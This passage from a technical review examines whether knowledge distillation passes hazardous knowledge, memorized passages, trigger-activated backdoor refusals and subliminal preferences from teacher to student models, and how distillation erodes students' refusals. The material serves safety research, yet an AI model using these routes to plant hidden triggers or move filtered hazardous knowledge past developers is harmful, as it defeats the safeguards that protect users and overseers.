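where p is the teacher's probability for the token, and y is 1 if the token comes next in the text and 0 if it doesn't. He and colleagues measured the training signal at α = 0.5. If the teacher gives the correct token almost no probability, the teacher's half of the loss adds almost nothing, and only the half from the text remains.

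The same formula gives opposite results for facts that the text states and facts that it leaves out. On the page about bread from the previous section, "the dough rises because of the" is followed by "yeast" in the original and "gas" in the edited version. The table shows the student's target probability for "yeast" at this position, using invented probabilities for the teacher.

| Teacher's probability for "yeast" | Page says "yeast" | Page says "gas" |
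|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| No teacher (the control) | 1 | 0 |

When the page states the fact, the control student always gets the stronger push toward it, and the gap is largest when the teacher is unsure. When the page omits the fact, the distilled student gets the stronger push, and the gap is largest when the teacher is confident. The table ignores everything the student learns at other positions, and real students don't fully reach these targets. But it shows why distillation can make a student worse at recalling ordinary facts and still teach it a fact that its text omits. The training mixture included Wikipedia and a lot of web text, which presumably stated many of the tested facts, so the study by He and colleagues mostly measured the case where the text states the fact.

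To get more reasoning ability without losing recall, He and colleagues tried distilling only on the 20% of tokens where the teacher was most certain and training on the rest in the ordinary way. Recall then averaged 29.3%, and after post-training the gap to the control had closed. This could be a bad choice for a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, because it would distill the tokens where the teacher is most confident about a fact the text leaves out.

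### Students memorize less of the text

Privacy researchers have studied a similar question about whole passages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages, one by logit distillation from the larger model and one by next-token prediction. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following 50 exactly.

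The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the control 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%. The student also had a lower loss on new text than the control, so it hadn't simply learned less. The reduction was larger in the other two model families, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the control had not. Both the teacher and the control had also memorized almost all the passages that the student memorized, and these shared passages tended to be repetitive and easy to predict.

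Text distillation was riskier on this measure. Students trained on the teacher's sampled text memorized about as much in total as those trained on its probabilities, but they picked up 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorized. This fits the previous section's argument that sampled text strongly conveys the teacher's first choice for each token and hardly conveys the alternatives. To reproduce 50 tokens exactly, a student must get the first choice right 50 times in a row.

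These memorization results are weak evidence about whether students learn facts. If the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 30% and another token 40%, the passage no longer counts as memorized, but the student has still learned much of the information. A student can also explain why bread rises without repeating any page word for word. The results suggest that a long, exact sequence is much less likely to survive distillation than a single fact.

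Other work on memorization agrees only in part. Singh (2025) also found less memorization after distilling from a fine-tuned teacher than after ordinary fine-tuning. *Investigating Memorization in Language Models Trained via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports substantially less memorization when the teacher and student had trained on different datasets, and adds that distillation made the student forget sequences it had memorized earlier. But in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that all six distillation methods they tested carried some privacy risk from the teacher to the student. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a given example was in the training data, and concluded that distillation alone gives that data only limited protection.

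### Gains that don't come from the teacher

A student can improve under distillation without learning anything from its teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) showed this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* by using a teacher that contained no information because it gave every class the same probability for every input. They kept the rest of the training the same. They compared these students with students trained by ordinary distillation and students trained without a teacher, in a study of more than 4,000 models covering images, audio and small language models.

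Students with the uninformative teacher often improved the most in accuracy and loss. A uniform target discourages a network from becoming too confident, which helps it on new data whether or not the target contains any knowledge. In most experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. But students were usually only slightly closer to their real teachers than the control models were, and in some settings they were no closer.

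Where students did become clearly more like their teachers, they copied the teachers' errors more than their correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured this by comparing how often the student and a control agreed with the teacher, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. For example, if the control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the inputs the teacher got right and the distilled student agrees on 91%, distillation has added 1 point of agreement. If the figures are 40% and 48% for the inputs the teacher got wrong, distillation has added 8 points.

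Part of the difference may reflect how much room there was to improve, because two well-trained models agree on most easy questions anyway. But errors are also the cases that most resemble random labels. A student trained on its own has little reason to make the same mistakes as a particular teacher, so shared mistakes are good evidence that something specific to the teacher passed to the student. A student could therefore still learn a few particular facts from its teacher, even though general gains are often no evidence of transfer.

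The uninformative teacher can serve as a further control in a test of hazardous knowledge. If a distilled student scores a few points higher than a student trained by next-token prediction, the developer should also train a student with the uninformative teacher. If that student improves just as much, the gain isn't evidence that the original teacher leaked hazardous knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

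The studies differ in what they tested and in how closely the student's data resembled it.

| Study | Teacher and student | Was the answer in the student's training text? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behrens and Zdeborová | Usually the same architecture | No | Students recovered many unseen labels |
| He and colleagues | 1 to 13 billion parameters into 1 billion | Probably, for many of the facts | Recall improved in pre-training and fell slightly in mid-training |
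| Borkar and colleagues | 12 billion parameters into 1.4 billion | Yes | Students memorized fewer passages |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Usually the same architecture and starting weights | No, the test inputs were new | Students were often only slightly closer to their teachers |

Using the same architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Mason-Williams and colleagues also did so and found little transfer. Behrens and Zdeborová also didn't need students of equal size. When the teacher had a hidden layer of 500 units and students recovered only part of the held-out labels, smaller students did better than large ones. A more important difference is probably that their teachers had memorized random labels, so everything a teacher had learned about a held-out example was specific to that teacher. On ordinary data, a control student learns most of the same patterns by itself, so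 the teacher can add little.

The studies also seem to contradict each other on temperature. A higher temperature helped students recover memorized labels in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, but made students less similar to their teachers in those of Mason-Williams and colleagues. The loss function may explain part of the difference. Mason-Williams and colleagues combined the KL loss with ordinary training on the true labels and left out the usual factor of τ², so raising the temperature also reduced the teacher's share of the training signal. Behrens and Zdeborová trained on the teacher's probabilities alone, so their loss had no other term to outweigh the teacher's. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced exact copying, possibly because it shifts weight from the teacher's first choice to its alternatives.

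### A fact that a refusing teacher knows well

A teacher that refuses a direct question about a hazardous fact may still assign that fact a probability close to 1 in ordinary text on the subject. Whether the student learns the fact depends mainly on whether the transfer text contains a position where the teacher assigns it that high probability.

If the text leads up to the fact but leaves it out, the teacher's confidence makes a leak more likely, as in the "gas" example. None of these studies shows that a student would learn the fact from text on unrelated subjects. The random-label results are the best reason to think this possible, but those students trained on data of the same kind as the held-out examples.

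Filtering out part of a subject therefore seems more dangerous than removing all of it. If a developer deletes the most detailed pages on baking but keeps the general ones, the situation is a little like the GPT-2 experiment, where the student sees many related examples with the teacher's full probabilities. In that experiment, the student learned most of the 20% of sequences that were removed from its data, although the recovery rates can't be carried over to real subjects.

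The student's earlier training also matters. In the study by He and colleagues, the facts the teacher predicted most confidently were mostly ones a student would learn from ordinary pre-training. A student trained on the same kind of web text as the teacher has probably learned those facts already, so distillation can teach it little more about them. If a developer has filtered the subject out of the student's pre-training but not the teacher's, the student lacks the facts that the teacher predicts most confidently. It is then more like the students that He and colleagues trained from scratch, for which distillation improved recall of the facts their teachers predicted confidently.

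A detail that the teacher barely learned is much less likely to pass to a student. The teacher may give the right token hardly more probability than several wrong ones, so a student that copies these probabilities perfectly will still usually get the detail wrong. When the dangerous part of a subject is a rare detail, the teacher's general confidence about the subject is therefore a poor guide to how much a student could learn.

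## Do behaviours the teacher keeps hidden pass to the student?

A student can pick up behaviours that never appear in its training text. It learns some of them as easily from the teacher's text as from the teacher's output probabilities, but it hardly learns others unless it trains on the probabilities.

### A hidden refusal and a memorized exam

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared text and logit distillation directly. They gave some teachers a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, that made them refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt but answer ordinary requests normally. They trained other teachers on the questions and answers of a multiple-choice exam. The teachers were small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, and each taught two students, a copy of its own starting model and a smaller model from the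 same family.

The transfer text was either 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued or the teacher's replies to 3,000 ordinary questions. For each kind of text, one student trained on the text itself and another on the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. None of the text contained an exam question or an example of the hidden refusal. The table shows averages over the four students.

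| Training | Refusals, best trigger | Refusals, all four triggers | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 26.3% | 72.7% |
| Text, number sequences | 1.1% | 2.1% | 29.4% | 75.1% |
| Logits, number sequences | 5.0% | 9.9% | 28.2% | 74.7% |
| Text, ordinary questions | 1.1% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 75.9% |
| Logits, ordinary questions | 57.5% | 31.0% | 31.1% | 75.2% |

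The hidden refusal passed through logits on ordinary questions and hardly at all through text. With the trigger that transferred best, students refused 57.5% of prompts on average, ranging from 19% for the smaller Qwen student to 85.5% for the larger Gemma student. The other three triggers averaged 22% or 23%. Students refused only about 4% of the same prompts without the trigger, so they had learned the condition as well as the refusal. They never repeated the teacher's fixed refusal sentence word for word, and some invented a reason for refusing, such as a typo in the question.

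Text distillation may still have changed the students' probabilities. When the trigger appeared, the larger Gemma model gave the tokens of the teacher's refusal sentence a geometric mean probability of about 4% before distillation, 25% after text distillation on ordinary questions and 56% after logit distillation (calculated from the log-probabilities that Mansurov and colleagues report). The text-distilled student was therefore closer to giving the hidden refusal than its replies showed. But this measurement had no control with an ordinary teacher, so part of the rise may come from training on the teacher's general style.

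Their explanation is that a trigger affects the teacher's predictions only where it appears, while exam training shifts them slightly at many positions. Sampled text can reveal the effects of exam training but contains little evidence of a trigger. More data may overcome this. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities over 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. The researchers also report transfer through sampled text alone, but that took 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher.

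The exam results are weaker than they look in the table. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers deliberately trained the teachers on 448 questions that included all 198 in the test, a subset called GPQA Diamond. This imitates a teacher contaminated with exam answers. The average gain of 4.8 points is fewer than ten questions, and chance alone moves a single score on a test this long by about three points. The researchers ran most of the experiments only once.

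A control with a clean teacher, one that hadn't trained on the exam, helps separate real transfer from general gains. Mansurov and colleagues ran it only for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B. After text distillation on ordinary questions, the student scored 26.3% with the clean teacher and 31.3% with the exam-trained one, a difference of ten questions. With number sequences, the scores were 28.3% and 29.8%, a difference of three questions, so most of that student's gain from number sequences didn't come from the teacher's exam training.

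ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, gives better evidence because the teachers trained on questions that weren't in the test. Qwen3-0.6B scored 47% to 52% after learning from the clean teacher and 55% to 57% after learning from the exam-trained one. The Gemma students hardly changed, but their teacher scored slightly lower than the model it started from, so it had no gain to pass on. All the teachers had trained to answer with a single letter, so some of the gain may be better test-taking. Even with logit distillation, the larger Qwen student picked up only about a sixth of its teacher's gain on GPQA, though both started from the same weights.

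### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

The number sequences come from a design published in 2025 by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for instance by telling it to love owls. They ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers, and delete any output that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a student on what remains, and then ask the student about the trait. The student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

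Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. It is also unclear what the student acquires, since it could mention owls more often without having learned anything about them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher favours the trait, an experiment can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only acquired the concept.

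Cloud and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with the MNIST digits. The network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three that stand for nothing. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit, a label or a digit output from the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The student classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

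In the experiment by Hinton and colleagues with the missing 3s, the teacher still gave a probability to "3" on every image, but in this experiment nothing in the student's training refers to digits. Only the weights connect the two tasks, because the meaningless outputs depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. If the student starts with nearly the same weights as the teacher, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training data are about.

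Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work through the algebra for a case where the teacher and student differ only by a vector added to their hidden states, and the same steps apply to a small difference in weights. Call the difference Δ. The teacher's logits differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each logit responds to a change in the weights. The gradient of the KL loss then pushes the student in the direction FΔ, where F depends on J and on the student's probabilities. The part of this push that points towards the teacher is

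$$\Delta \cdot F\Delta = \text{average over positions of } \operatorname{Var}_{i \sim p}(\delta_i)$$

where δᵢ is the difference between the teacher's and student's logits for token i, and the variance weights each token by its probability pᵢ. A variance is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher.

But the variance can be tiny. Suppose a teacher has learned about baking, and its logits differ from the student's only for "yeast", which is 2 higher. On a page about bread, where the student gives "yeast" a probability of 10%, the variance is 0.36. On a page about bicycles, where the probability is one in a million, it is 0.000004, about 90,000 times smaller. Real training changes many logits at once, so the ratio in a real model could be very different. Still, unrelated text can teach a student about baking only to the extent that learning about baking changed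 the teacher's predictions on that text.

The theorem covers only a single step. Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss with the gradient that would improve digit recognition throughout a training run. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the teacher's meaningless outputs as well as before. This small but consistent component had therefore produced almost all the transfer. A proposed defence that keeps the student close to its starting probabilities early in training weakened the component only temporarily, and accuracy still reached 49%.

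### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same weights, but it can happen when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models. Published versions of these models differ in their starting weights, training data or data order, and the researchers trained two more Pythia models to vary the starting weights alone. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences the teachers generated as text. Control students learned from teachers without the preference. The researchers counted how often a student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control did. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

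| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, more students beat the controls than chance could explain. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models came only after the students had trained so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

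The advantage of a shared start mostly disappeared when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The students wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal or related words. Students became more likely to name the animal whether or not they shared starting weights, data or data order with the teacher, and students that were the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of different sizes. This happened with reverse KL, which gives only a weak signal about tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

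Tang and colleagues then kept only the teacher's top k tokens at each position, using a forward KL loss. Preferences transferred most strongly when the loss kept between 5 and 30 tokens, and less strongly when it kept all 50,304. By contrast, Behrens and Zdeborová had suggested that such cuts might stop a student from recovering what its teacher memorized. Words related to the teacher's favourite animal were among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model, so the cut kept much of the signal. The loss may also have exaggerated that signal. The researchers didn't rescale the kept probabilities, so the loss is smallest when the student gives each kept token the teacher's probability divided by the total of the kept ones. If ten tokens hold 70% of the probability, this pulls the student towards about 1.4 times the teacher's probability for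 each.

To see how much of the preference passed through the animal's name, the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. With k set to 10, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the baseline when the teacher and student were the same model. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Between different models, then, the preference passed mainly because the teacher gave words for the animal a higher probability on ordinary text. The little transfer that remained may not have been fully hidden either, since related words could still have been in the loss.

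For hazardous knowledge, the first thing to measure is therefore the probability the teacher gives the subject's vocabulary on unrelated pages. If that probability rarely rises, the strongest route in this study would transfer little of the knowledge. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on documents about the animal, which is presumably why words about it came up so often. A teacher that learned about baking among trillions of tokens of other text is less likely to raise the probability of baking words on a page about bicycles.

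The teachers' behaviour did not fully predict what they passed on. When Tang and colleagues rewrote the teachers' training documents in the first person, the teachers' preference became stronger but the students picked up less of it. By analogy, two teachers that refuse equally often might differ in what they pass to a student.

### What carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that most of the effect comes from a single steering vector. Researchers add such a vector to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues did with their harmfulness direction. Blank and colleagues computed one for a trait, such as a preference for cats, by taking the teacher's average hidden state when instructed to have the trait and subtracting its average without that instruction. After distillation on number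 sequences, the student's hidden states had shifted in nearly the same direction.

Several tests support this. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it express the trait without fine-tuning, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students learned almost nothing. The vector also predicted which traits would pass. For four of sixteen animals, adding it to the original model never produced the preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

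On this account, a vector can affect both number sequences and preferences, so a student that learns the vector from numbers also gets the preference. The vector's effects on numbers differ from model to model, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, since adding it to the original model didn't fully reproduce the student's preference.

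Other explanations concern which parts of the data carry the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that making one more likely also raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued after they excluded the entangled tokens, and traced it to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. Tang and colleagues found that token frequencies alone can carry part of the preference. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had found that similar shuffling removed most of the effect, so how much the frequencies carry seems to depend on the model.

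Tang and colleagues also dispute parts of the vector account. They got transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, whereas Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the update size separately for each weight. They also found that the link between a vector's strength and transfer was no longer detectable once they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference.

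The vector account helps explain why probabilities work better than text. Chen and colleagues gave a teacher a known vector and trained a student to find it from number sequences. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when it had the full probabilities, but remained well short after tens of thousands when it had only sampled text. Yet the first training step pointed in nearly the same direction in both cases, so the sampling noise seemed to have averaged out.

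Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the matrix F. Some components of the vector strongly affect the teacher's predictions about numbers and others hardly affect them. After k steps with learning rate η, a student that trains on probabilities has recovered a share

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of each component, where λ measures how strongly the component affects the predictions. If ηλ is 0.1, the student has 99% of the component after 50 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, it has only 5% after 50 steps and needs about 5,000 to reach 99%. Continuing for that long does no harm with exact probabilities. With sampled text, each step also repeats the same sampling errors, and in the weak components these eventually swamp the signal. In their approximation, the final error in a component is proportional to 1/√(λN), where N is the number of sampled tokens. A component with a hundredth of the effect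 on the transfer text therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens.

This matters for unrelated text, where any knowledge the teacher has of a missing subject would have only weak effects. Logit distillation can pick up those effects from far less data than text distillation needs. But the experiment was much simpler than ordinary distillation, because the teacher and student were the same frozen model and the student had to learn only one vector of a few thousand numbers.

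### Teachers with weakened refusals

A weakened tendency to refuse can also pass through text that contains nothing harmful. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to five different degrees. The teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started as copies of the original models trained on the replies. A control student trained on replies by the unmodified teacher. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to each model, used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies, and computed

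$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{original teacher's unsafe rate}}$$

A value of 0 means that none of the teacher's change passed on, and 1 means that all of it did.

The Qwen teacher with the weakest refusals gave unsafe replies to 92% of the requests and its student to 60%, against 4% for the original model and 6% for the control, so τ was 0.61. Transfer rose steadily as the teacher's refusals weakened. With Llama-2, the teacher's refusals had to weaken further before the student changed much. When the teacher gave unsafe replies to 45% of the requests, the student did so for only 5%, but when the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%. The highest τ for Llama-2 was 0.32, excluding the mildest setting, where the teacher had barely changed and τ is unreliable. At the setting that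 gave 0.32, 19% of the teacher's replies had become incoherent.

With only 100 requests, the figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Qwen's 60% is about 50% to 69%, still far above the control. The study also had no control with a randomly altered teacher, so general damage to the teacher might explain part of the effect. The transfer may not have been entirely hidden, because a teacher that rarely refuses probably also answers harmless questions with fewer warnings, and a student can copy this pattern from the text.

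These results show students becoming more willing to answer. König and colleagues didn't test whether the unsafe replies were accurate, and the students already had their own knowledge of the subjects before training. Even fine-tuning on harmless text without a weakened teacher can reduce refusals. The next section covers what can be inferred about a model's knowledge when it refuses less.

### From a preference to a procedure

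Dubiński and colleagues come closest to showing that text on other subjects can teach a student something it didn't know. They built a small random network with 420 parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. The network could not have appeared in any language model's pre-training data. A teacher based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs. The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed everything containing digits or words used in the task from both the text and the probabilities the student trained on.

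A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs. The teacher explained 92%, and a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples explained 27%. An identical student trained on the teacher's sampled text explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Results for two other random networks were similar but weaker. A steering vector optimized for the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs but much worse on inputs outside the teacher's training range, so the student had learned more than a single vector could easily supply.

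This is an exception to the idea that only simple traits pass through unrelated data, and it depended on the teacher's output probabilities. Existing skills were easier to transfer. In another experiment, a student trained only on a teacher's sampled answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27% to 60% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95%.

The teacher learned the random-network skill after pre-training, so the student could share the teacher's starting weights and still lack the skill. A refusing teacher, however, usually learned about a hazardous subject during pre-training. A student that starts from the same pre-trained weights already has the knowledge, and a student whose developer filtered the subject out of pre-training has different weights. Tang and colleagues showed that preferences can pass through probabilities between models with different weights, but their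 experiments didn't cover new skills.

In all these experiments, the student also picked up much less than a procedure. A preference for bears mostly raises the probability of a few words. The hidden refusal is one habit with one condition, and the GPQA gain is about ten more correct answers to four-option questions. Even on the random network, the student's answers were off by 3.7 on average, compared with 1.05 for the teacher and 5.5 for a formula that always gives the average answer. A student that learned baking this roughly might know that warmth makes dough rise faster but still get the temperature, time and amount of yeast wrong. None of these studies tested whether a student could write a correct multi-step procedure that was missing from its transfer text.

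## Does a distilled student that refuses less also know more?

Students often refuse fewer harmful requests after distillation, even when the teacher refuses reliably and the transfer text is harmless. None of the experiments below shows that these students also gained hazardous knowledge. The researchers mostly counted how often a student complied with harmful requests, and that count also rises when a student refuses less without knowing more.

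### Refusals lost on harmless instructions

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran logit distillation on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. They used three teacher-student pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and students of 2 or 3 billion. All six were finished chat models that already refused harmful requests. The loss gave equal weight to forward KL and to next-token prediction on the reference answers. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher.

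They formatted the training text either as plain text or with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. They then used automated judges to measure how often each student complied with harmful requests. The table shows results on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, the two benchmarks with the larger effects, for students trained with the chat template.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
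|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Compliance rose in every distilled student, but in half of the rows it rose slightly more with fine-tuning alone, without a teacher. The biggest change, Gemma's jump on SORRY-Bench, is therefore not evidence of what the teacher's probabilities carry. On HarmBench, distillation raised compliance more than fine-tuning did, by 17 points for Llama and 6 points for Gemma. Compliance was lower on the study's two other benchmarks, where several of the fine-tuning scores are hard to compare because they look like fractions printed among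 percentages.

Plain-text training preserved refusals better in most cases. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, though Llama's on HarmBench still more than doubled, to 29.8%. In Budathoki and colleagues' test of formats on Llama and Gemma, the large increases in compliance came when teacher and student read the text in the same format. When the formats differed, compliance stayed within 2.3 points of its original level, whichever of the two had the chat template. This doesn't quite match their conclusion that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. The teacher had the same knowledge in all of these runs, so its knowledge alone can't explain why compliance rose in only some of them.

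The students could clearly give some of the harmful answers before distillation. With the same weights, the undistilled Llama student complied with 12% of HarmBench requests in the usual test format and 35% in another. After distillation, it complied with 40% in the usual format, not much more than the undistilled model did in the other.

The researchers also looked for changes in the students' hidden states. They computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, much as Zhao and colleagues did, and compared it before and after distillation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. The similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after training with the chat template, and at least 0.97 after training on plain text. These results fit a loss of refusals, but part of the shift may only reflect the training itself, because the harmless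 prompts came from the collection the students had trained on. The measure may also mix a model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate.

### Refusals lost while copying refusals

Training a student on refusals doesn't reliably protect it either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller chat models on its replies. They used text distillation because o1-mini doesn't expose its logits. They tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

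The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts. After distillation, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, the 16.6-point rise reported in the abstract. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7%, so the 16.6-point figure is somewhat high, and the change for Llama was not statistically significant. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also gave more unsafe replies, with increases of 0.9 to 8.4 points.

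The kind of refusal seems to be part of the explanation. An AI judge classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving anything harmful away. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama gave unsafe replies to 5.9% of the prompts and Qwen to 4.0%, both lower than before distillation. Gemma's rate was still 12%. The researchers think that boundary replies make it harder for a student to learn what to refuse, though training on a smaller dataset may also account for some of the improvement. Boundary replies are also the only part of the training text with much information about the sensitive subjects, so in principle they could have taught the students something. They are unlikely to have taught technical knowledge, since the examples that Zhang and colleagues give include controversial history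 and unsafe role-play.

A student can give more unsafe replies after distillation because its language skills have improved. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Afterwards, the share of invalid replies fell by about 10% and the share of unsafe replies rose correspondingly. The student had learned to write coherent replies in Swahili, but it may already have known the content in English.

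Other studies have used distillation to improve safety. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) transferred the judgments of guard models, which screen for harmful content, into soft prompts, short sequences of trained vectors placed before a user's text. Training with losses based on KL divergence and a related measure made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models substantially safer with little loss of usefulness. The method didn't change the students' own weights, so although refusals increased, there is no reason to think that knowledge decreased. Refusals can also decrease without an increase in knowledge.

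### Is logit distillation worse than text distillation?

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, compared how distillation methods affect safety. According to Zhang and colleagues, text and logit distillation both weakened students' safety, and logit distillation weakened it more, by "+50% compared to black box", where black box means text distillation. They don't explain what the 50% refers to, so the figure is evidence only that logit distillation did more damage, not of how much more. If a text-distilled student complied with 20% of harmful requests, an increase of half would bring a logit-distilled one to 30%, while an increase of 50 percentage points would bring it to 70%.

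Zhang and colleagues also report the submission's two explanations. One is that the meaning of the students' replies drifted in unexpected ways. The other is that logit distillation raised the students' token-level epistemic uncertainty during safety tests. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, rather than from the fact that many words could come next.

Uncertainty could weaken refusals. Suppose a student opens its reply to a question about baking with "I" 99% of the time before distillation, and 80% of the time afterwards because it has become less certain. The other 20% goes to other openings, some of which begin an answer, so the student answers more often without having learned anything about baking. If the submission's explanation is right, it counts against the student having gained knowledge, since learning the subject from its teacher should make the student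 more certain about it.

The explanation is compatible with Cui and Pei's finding that students trained on one sampled reply per question varied less than their teacher. Such a student could keep its most common response, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. But the teacher's small probability of complying can't by itself explain a large loss of refusals, because a student that copied the teacher exactly would refuse just as often. A student that complies more must differ from its teacher on harmful requests. This is easy to understand when the transfer text contains only harmless instructions, as in the experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, because the student never trains at the positions where the teacher would refuse.

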